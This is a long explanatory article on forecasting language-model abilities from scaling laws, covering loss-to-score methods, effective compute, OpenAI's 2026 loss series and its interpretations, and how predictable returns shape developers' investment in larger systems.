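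The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fails, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous measures and in the loss on individual examples.

Smoother scoring is still useful for forecasting because it shows progress that an all-or-nothing score hides. But a user who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with only one wrong digit, so the developer also has to predict when the all-or-nothing score will rise.

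### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The developer fits one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to the test score, and then combines them. Gadre and colleagues did this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text. Their second curve was

error = ε − k·exp(−γL),

where L is the loss, the error is the average share of wrong answers over several tasks, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. With the made-up values ε = 0.75, k = 3 and γ = 1, the error is 60% at a loss of 3.0, 50% at 2.5 and 34% at 2.0. Equal falls in loss therefore bring growing gains in the score, although each fall takes more compute than the one before.

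The method forecast the results of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much compute to train as all the runs behind the forecast combined. The table gives the difference between the forecast and measured error rates, as a percentage of the measured rate.

| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
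| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 80% | 26% | 82% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

Forecasting errors on different tasks partly cancel when averaged, so the forecasts of the average were very good even though most forecasts for single tasks were poor. The 0.05% forecasting error was also partly luck, since it rose to 10.6% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the second fit. Fitting the second curve took about ten times as much compute as fitting the first, because very small models score too close to chance to show how task error depends on loss.

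They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance. The method is therefore best supported for averages over tasks that small models can already partly do.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta changed both steps for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta first forecast the loss on the correct answers to the test questions, instead of the loss on general text, and then converted this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. It published the result for ARC Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, where the forecast was only slightly too low.

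The first step extrapolated 3,800-fold from Meta's small runs. For the second, Meta added results from its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had taken about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. These results supplied the upper part of the S-shaped curve, so the second step extrapolated much less far. Meta also had to assume that the same curve held for both model families, despite their different training text and tokenizers. The forecast was still accurate, but ARC Challenge was easy to forecast. The finished model scored 96.9% after further training, which left little room for a forecast to be too high.

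Some researchers predict test scores without using the loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a law with two constants that predicts accuracy from compute and works for tasks on which models already score above chance. Bu and colleagues extended their formula for whole training curves to test scores such as accuracy on HellaSwag, so a developer can also forecast how a score will change during a training run.

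### GPT-4: one success and one reversal

For GPT-4, OpenAI forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It recorded the forecasts before training finished and used only information from before training began. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that produce a working program. OpenAI found that

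average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k).

Taking the logarithm undoes the effect in the ten-step example. If the pass rate is p^10, its logarithm is 10 times the logarithm of p, which changes as smoothly as the accuracy on one step. Suppose the logarithm of the pass rate follows a power law, halving each time compute is multiplied by a certain factor. A pass rate of 1% then rises unevenly with each multiplication, to 10%, 32% and 56%.

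The method works only when pass rates are above zero. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, estimating its pass rate well takes thousands of attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The forecasts therefore covered only problems that much smaller models could sometimes solve.

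Another test, Hindsight Neglect, shows how a trend can mislead. Models must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the outcome. The right answer depends on the odds, but in the worked examples the good bets all win and the bad ones all lose, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome. The test came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so a developer extending the earlier results would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

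### How often single tasks are predictable

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how scores changed with loss on all 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' list. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple curve. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

This figure comes from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and many of the tasks were hard for models of that size. Some tasks with no trend might show one among larger models, so the figure is not a general failure rate. It does show how much the good forecasts of averages depended on choosing suitable tasks.

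The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on RedPajama with models trained on C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached a good score at a higher loss than the C4 models. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but improved steadily in another group's, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways.

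Better scoring helps with some of these problems, but Lourie and colleagues concluded from a 2026 study of small models that well-chosen measures reduce irregular scaling without removing it.

### A learned predictor

If no single formula suits every task, a developer can train a neural network to recognise the different patterns. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called NeuNeu. Its inputs are a model's test scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It outputs a forecast score with an uncertainty range. Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 published training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

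They then gave NeuNeu the first 20% of new runs and had it forecast the rest. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which are S-shaped curves that predict score from loss. The logistic laws did worse even though they were given the true later losses, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. NeuNeu also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks missing from its training data.

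The size of the improvement varied by task. On HellaSwag, the error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell only from 6.5 to 5.3. NeuNeu's uncertainty range was meant to contain about 80% of the results, and it contained 77.6%. When Hu and colleagues compared pairs of runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws.

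Most of this advantage came from the early scores, since a version of NeuNeu without the token probabilities still achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. The logistic laws could not adjust to the run in progress, so the comparison doesn't show that a network is better at forecasting from loss alone. NeuNeu also needs a run that has already started, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks. It can help a developer decide which runs to continue, but not whether to train a much larger model.

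### When equal loss means equal ability

All these methods become more useful if models with the same loss have the same abilities. A developer could then learn what one model can do and apply the result to any other design that reaches the same loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested a version of this idea with more than 6,000 saved models. They found that the loss on the correct answers to test questions followed

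L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where L_text is the loss on ordinary text and the two E's are floors. The curve hardly changed with the model's size, its training settings or the length of text that it read at once. It changed a great deal with the training data. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is a different design that keeps a running summary of the text.

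| Training text | Design | Average loss on five kinds of text | Average loss on correct test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

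The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 have the same average loss on ordinary text, but their losses on the test answers differ by 0.74. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on ordinary text but do worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text usually have losses within 0.03 of each other, although the gap is 0.16 for FineWeb-Edu.

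Lourie and colleagues (2026) called this relationship the perplexity–capability correspondence, meaning that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities. That claim goes further than the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, even though its loss on the answers fell along the expected curve.

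Du and colleagues provide more direct evidence on accuracy. They trained models of different sizes with the same training text, tokenizer and network design, and found that models with the same loss had nearly the same test scores. They found the same pattern in Meta's published results for its first Llama models, except that the largest model, early in its training, did worse than smaller models at the same loss, perhaps because of how Meta had smoothed its charts.

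The correspondence may have other exceptions. Some public models that use one table for both the first and last layers did not fit Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curves, though the researchers did not test whether the shared table was the cause. They also cite work in which adding layers during training changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy. The comparison holds only for models that get the same reinforcement learning and thinking time.

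OpenAI associates certain abilities with levels of loss on its own code, but another company's model with the same loss may lack those abilities because the two companies train on different text.

### Known tests and new abilities

Forecasting a score is easiest when the test already exists and small models can do part of it. The developer can then choose a measure that changes smoothly, such as the logarithm of the pass rate, and extrapolate it to larger models. Predicting a new ability is harder because smaller models may show no progress on any measure, or nobody may have thought to test for it.

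If all of Du and colleagues' models had stopped at a loss of 2.3, just short of the threshold they found, every one would have scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. Even a perfect forecast that a new model would reach a loss of 2.0 would not have let them predict that its score would rise. Once some models had fallen below 2.2, they could expect others trained on the same text to improve at about the same point. Researchers can therefore use results from existing models to predict a new model's abilities from its loss, but only down to the lowest loss that an existing model has reached.

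Even when a test is available, researchers can misinterpret scores that don't improve with scale. When GPT-3 failed at WiC, Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be its design, which processes text in only one direction. They proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, which kept the one-way design, later did better than chance when Google increased it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

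Wei and colleagues also counted dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They thought new abilities were most likely to appear on these tasks, but had no way to predict at what scale. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that this unpredictability worries safety researchers because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning. If their explanation holds for that ability, a test that gives credit for partial success could reveal progress earlier, as long as someone writes it before developers train the larger model.

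## From compute to calendar dates

A scaling law can predict the loss of a training run that uses 10^28 FLOP, but not the year that run will happen. To predict the date, a forecaster has to estimate how fast training compute will grow and how fast better methods and data will reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Errors in these two rates usually change the predicted date much more than errors in the scaling law do.

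### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two growth rates in one number. It is the compute that an older recipe would need to match a newer model:

effective compute = compute × efficiency gain.

Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute as a year ago, and its new recipe reaches the same loss with half as much compute as the old one. Its effective compute has grown eightfold, so the forecaster can put eight times last year's compute into the law fitted to the old recipe.

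With the best split between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.178) under the refitted Chinchilla law. Ten times the effective compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, since 10^(−0.178) = 0.66. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times the effective compute.

This calculation assumes that a better recipe saves the same share of compute at every scale. Hestness and colleagues' results support this assumption, since better network designs lowered the error lines without making them steeper. But researchers usually measure efficiency gains on small models, and the gains may differ for large ones.

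### Growth in compute

Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. A single company's runs can differ greatly from this trend. If GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, as tmychow estimated, three years of fourfold growth would bring runs to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. But Sam McCandlish, a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws and later a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them far less. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the frontier.

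Those models used less than a sixteenth of the compute the trend implies. This comparison shows that compute alone is a poor guide to when a given ability will arrive. It doesn't refute the trend, because other companies may have trained much larger models.

### Gains from data and methods

To measure how much of the improvement comes from better text and how much from better models, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one open training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Newer collections draw on crawls of the whole web and use much more elaborate filters, such as a classifier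 trained to recognise text that improves a model.

Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because the models had learned from different text and comparing their losses would have been unfair. With 10^19 FLOP per run, better data had the same effect as 12.0 times the compute, and better models had the same effect as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the gains gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

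The runs had a budget of 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different balance between text quality and quantity in large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, especially since strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times.

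Many improvements to models made large runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting it into the available memory. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit, so for large models the figure for data is probably too high and the figure for models too low. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data, which is text written by other models.

In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, training on educational web pages gave much better results on test answers without lowering the loss on ordinary text. The 12.0-fold gain was measured by test scores, so some of it may not reflect lower loss on ordinary text. Putting all of it into a formula for loss would then overstate how much the loss falls.

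### One forecast, six dates

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when a later model will have half as much reducible loss. Under the refitted law, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the effective compute. The table starts with an assumed threefold yearly gain from data and methods, then uses Patel and Han's figure of 1.9 instead. In the last row, compute stops growing, the data stops improving, and only the gains from better models continue.

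| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from data and methods | Time for a tenfold increase in effective compute | Reducible loss halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 11 months | mid-2028 |
| 4 times | 1.9 times | 14 months | late 2028 |
| 4 times | none | 20 months | late 2029 |
| 2 times | 1.9 times | 21 months | late 2029 |
| none | 1.9 times | 43 months | early 2033 |
| none | 1.24 times | nearly 11 years | late 2044 |

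In the second row, for example, effective compute grows 4 × 1.9 = 7.6-fold a year, so a 49-fold increase takes ln 49 / ln 7.6 = 1.9 years. Replacing the refitted exponent of 0.178 with the original 0.155 would raise the required increase to 87-fold but delay the date by only about four months.

The fifth row is probably too optimistic, because finding better methods takes compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress in methods is proportional to

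(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling compute alone by 37%. If AI systems do more of the research but the supply of chips doesn't grow, progress speeds up much less than labour grows. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli's main conclusion doesn't depend on them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the likely growth in research compute.

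### Money, chips, power and text

Five years of fourfold growth would multiply a run's compute by about 1,000. The table shows what that would require, assuming in round numbers that the run lasts 100 days and that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling. The prices are based on Czech and colleagues' cost estimate for Llama 3's compute budget, which works out to about $57 million for 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows the optimal number of training tokens under the refitted Chinchilla law.

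| Compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Chips | Power | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $57 million | 12,000 | 23 megawatts | 16 trillion |
| 10^27 | $570 million | 120,000 | 230 megawatts | 50 trillion |
| 10^28 | $5.7 billion | 1.2 million | 2.3 gigawatts | 155 trillion |
| 10^29 | $57 billion | 12 million | 23 gigawatts | 480 trillion |

The costs cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or staff. Cheaper and more efficient chips would reduce the first three requirements. A 200-day run would need half as many chips and half the power, but the same energy.

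The need for text grows more slowly, about threefold for every tenfold increase in compute, but it is the hardest need to meet by spending more. The training run in the last row would need about 30 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3, and the text on the web grows by only about 3% a year. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, training on 130 trillion tokens four times would be nearly as useful as training on 480 trillion fresh ones. Beyond that, developers would need larger models, ensembles or synthetic data. Patel and Han think the main source of pretraining progress could stall if synthetic data proves to be of little use, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

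### OpenAI's losses by date

A forecaster can also leave out compute and plot loss directly against time. The losses Pachocki published in November 2026 make this possible for OpenAI's models. They cover 13 base models, measured after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. All were tested on the same code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss.

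| Model | Loss | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| One newer model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities |

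Pachocki doesn't know what the abilities in the last row will be, and says perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. After OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a company chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027.

The table matches abilities to losses in hindsight. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The table is therefore weak evidence that a loss of 0.70 will bring another large change, although the earlier entries are a reason to look for one.

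### Seven times faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's series for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later said the loss fell four to ten times as fast, depending on the fit.

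The forecast depends on which line is used. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

Neither rate is enough to calculate how quickly effective compute was growing, because nobody knows the floor for this code. Suppose the loss was 0.90 when the pace changed and the floor was 0.5. The reducible loss was then 0.40, and a fall of 0.156 a year was 39% of it. Dividing 0.39 by the exponent of 0.178 gives 2.19, and e^2.19 is 8.9, so effective compute was growing about ninefold a year. The table shows the same calculation for other floors.

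| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 8.9 times |
| 0.7 | 1.9 times | 80 times |

The exponent comes from DeepMind's fit for general text, but Aghajanyan and colleagues' fits for code give almost the same value, 0.17. With any of these floors, growth before 2026 was no faster than Patel and Han's gains from data and methods would produce alone. With a floor of 0.5 or lower, the pace since then is close to what those gains and fourfold growth in compute would produce together. So the years before 2026 may be the unusual part of the series.

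That fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), where gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied its accumulated research, and used its spare compute for a quick succession of larger runs. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the end of a two-year research effort. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

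The other main possibility is that research itself has sped up, partly because AI systems now do some of it. thezvi takes OpenAI's figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

Anthropic's losses offer a partial check. Jared Kaplan, a lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It also appears to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat, as Techkoll reports. This makes it more likely that a catch-up at OpenAI is a large part of the explanation, but there may also have been a smaller acceleration at both companies.

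### Doubts about the measurements

Some of the break could come from the way OpenAI measured the losses. For example, thezvi notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary. If it split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 with the old tokenizer (0.904 × 0.95). GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by 0.05 instead of less than 0.01, and the flat part of the curve would be steeper. Such an error would make the later acceleration look too large, but it couldn't produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

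The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. All 13 models predicted the same code, so an unusually hard passage would raise all their losses and mostly leave comparisons between them unchanged. A small sample from one company's code could still favour some models, for example if newer ones were trained on more text that resembled it.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. One criticism is that developers now train their models on more code, so a test on code exaggerates recent progress. Ivanov examined this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Ivanov measured their base models' losses on web pages, code and other text written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers.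 The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice among them hardly changed the relationship between loss and general ability. This weakens the criticism, but OpenAI's models were not among the 19.

The chart's horizontal axis also shows dates, not compute. Raschka asked for the same plot against training FLOP, which would show whether the fall in 2026 came from much larger runs on an existing curve or from a better recipe that lowered the curve. A forecaster would treat the two cases differently, because larger runs will eventually reach limits on money, chips and power, while a better recipe has no such limit until the loss nears its floor.

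### Dates for abilities

Predicting when models will reach a certain loss is not enough to predict when they will gain an ability, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve what the finished model can do while hardly changing the base model's loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives scores from Anthropic's index of general capabilities next to OpenAI's losses.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
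|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic saw a similar mismatch between loss and score in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a loss-based forecast would miss. The fit used a model's release date and its base model's loss to predict the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About 52% of the yearly gain (interval 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished models.

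Some forecasters extrapolate the trend in scores over time directly. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. It fitted each curve to early models and tested it on later ones, mainly over the following six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on three of the measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

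Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data couldn't determine the growth rate, and the choice of curve matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

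Loss and ability therefore began improving faster at different times. Ability began to rise faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while the loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a matching break in trend. METR researchers suggested in December that the timing differed because models also vary in how well they use a long output, such as many steps of written reasoning, and improving that skill can raise test scores with little change in loss. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. If the researchers are right, a dated forecast of ability needs two trends, one for the base model's loss and one for how much a model gains from writing more.

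## How predictable returns encourage larger systems

Developers use loss forecasts to decide whether a large run is worth paying for. According to one argument, scaling laws push companies towards ever larger systems because a predictable gain makes a large run less risky, which makes it easier to raise the money. Rivals can fit the same curve and reach the same conclusion, so each company expects to fall behind if it waits.

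Some invented numbers show how the first step works. Suppose a run costs $100 million and will earn $150 million if the model turns out as planned, and nothing if it doesn't. With a 60% chance of success, the developer should expect to lose $10 million. If it first spends $2 million on small runs that let its engineers find and fix most of the faults, and this raises the chance to 90%, it should expect to gain $33 million after paying for all the runs.

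A scaling law lowers the technical risk of a training run, but most of the commercial risk remains because the law forecasts only the model's loss, not what customers will pay. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.5 matched its projection, yet the model still seemed poor value for money.

### What developers said

Several developers have said that the curves influenced them. When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, they cited the 2020 laws as evidence that loss improves smoothly with scale. Anthropic's founders include several of the researchers behind those laws. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that members of its founding team had shown in 2019 that larger models and more data improve AI predictably, and had then led the work on GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that it appears "you can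 spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains".

These are good evidence about the companies' reasoning, but both were raising money at the time and had an interest in making the returns sound dependable.

However, the growth in compute began before the scaling laws. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It therefore grew more than elevenfold a year, compared with the fourfold growth that Kim and colleagues estimate for recent pretraining. The early runs were cheap enough to grow quickly without billions of dollars in funding. But OpenAI was already planning for billions in March 2019, when it set up a company that could take outside investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, six months before Kaplan and colleagues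 published. OpenAI's staff may have seen early versions of the curves by then, but the laws probably strengthened a plan the company already had.

### More parameters, then more text

The effect of scaling laws on how developers divided compute is easier to trace. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most extra compute into parameters, and developers followed that advice for two years.

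| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
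| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this series of increasingly large models to the 2020 paper. The table also supports the third step of the argument, that rivals can draw the same curve. Within about two years of OpenAI publishing its scaling laws, four other groups had each trained a model larger than GPT-3.

Following the advice wasted compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, MT-NLG should have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla (1.99 against 1.97), even though it took 46% more compute to train. With the best split between parameters and tokens, about a third of MT-NLG's compute would have achieved the same loss. These figures are approximate because the law was fitted to models trained on DeepMind's data.

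Developers quickly stopped competing on parameter count after the Chinchilla paper came out in March 2022. Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2 described its largest version as significantly smaller than PaLM but trained with more compute. Llama 3.1 405B has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on 52 times as much text.

Compute rose about 120-fold over the same period. Correcting the law changed how developers used their compute, but there is no sign that it changed how much they wanted. If the curve alone had set compute budgets, at least some developers might have chosen to use less after learning that they could reach the same loss with a third of the compute.

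### Capital, rivals and other causes

Investors seldom publish their reasons, so the second step is hard to test. An Anthropic fundraising deck, which TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, shows how one company made its case to them. Anthropic proposed a model ten times as capable as any then available, and estimated that it would take around 10^25 FLOP of training compute and cost $1 billion over 18 months. It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

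The warning has not come true among the leaders. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best released model in late 2026 scored 179.4 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and OpenAI's scored 176.4, though the two were not tested in quite the same way. These scores don't show whether a newcomer could still catch up.

The clearest statement of the fourth step came from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He argued that data centres last a long time and that Google could use any spare capacity for its other products, reasons that have little to do with loss curves.

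Spending has grown much larger since. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

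Final pretraining runs can account for only a small part of the $3 trillion, which would pay for more than 50,000 runs of 10^26 FLOP at about $57 million each. Much of the capacity must be for serving customers, research experiments, reinforcement learning and ordinary cloud computing, so a scaling law for pretraining cannot justify the total on its own.

Revenue is a more direct cause of larger systems. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's computing capacity and annual revenue had both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Friar attributed this to a cycle in which compute leads to better models, which bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. The figures fit that account, but they would look much the same if demand came first and OpenAI bought chips to keep up with it.

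Falling chip prices contribute less to the growth in training compute than rising spending does. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, roughly the historical rate, then a fourfold annual increase in a run's compute still requires spending to grow 2.9-fold.

With the cheaper chips and Patel and Han's 1.9-fold yearly gain from data and methods, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $380 million next year and $140 million the year after. A developer with no competitors would therefore often do better to wait, but one with competitors may pay the extra $620 million to avoid a year's delay.

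People inside AI companies can want to slow down and still not do it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in a September 2026 essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The essay is dated three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

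### Are the returns any good?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws behind the rush to build larger systems show very poor returns. Ord doesn't dispute that the curves are regular, but objects that halving the loss takes a million times the compute under the 2020 law. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required rises with the twentieth power of accuracy.

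Charts can hide how much compute each gain requires. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord looks at graphs where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. A straight line on such a graph looks like steady progress, but if a score rises ten points for every tenfold increase in compute, going from 50% to 90% takes 10,000 times as much compute. Ord applied this to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which improves when it uses more compute on each answer. Ord could not tell from the chart alone whether o1's gains were better than those of brute force, such as trying many answers, but guessed that they were.

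The millionfold figure comes from a scaling law with no minimum loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, which has one, halving the reducible loss (the part above the minimum) takes only 49 times the compute, but no amount of compute can halve the total loss. Neither figure measures how useful a lower loss is.

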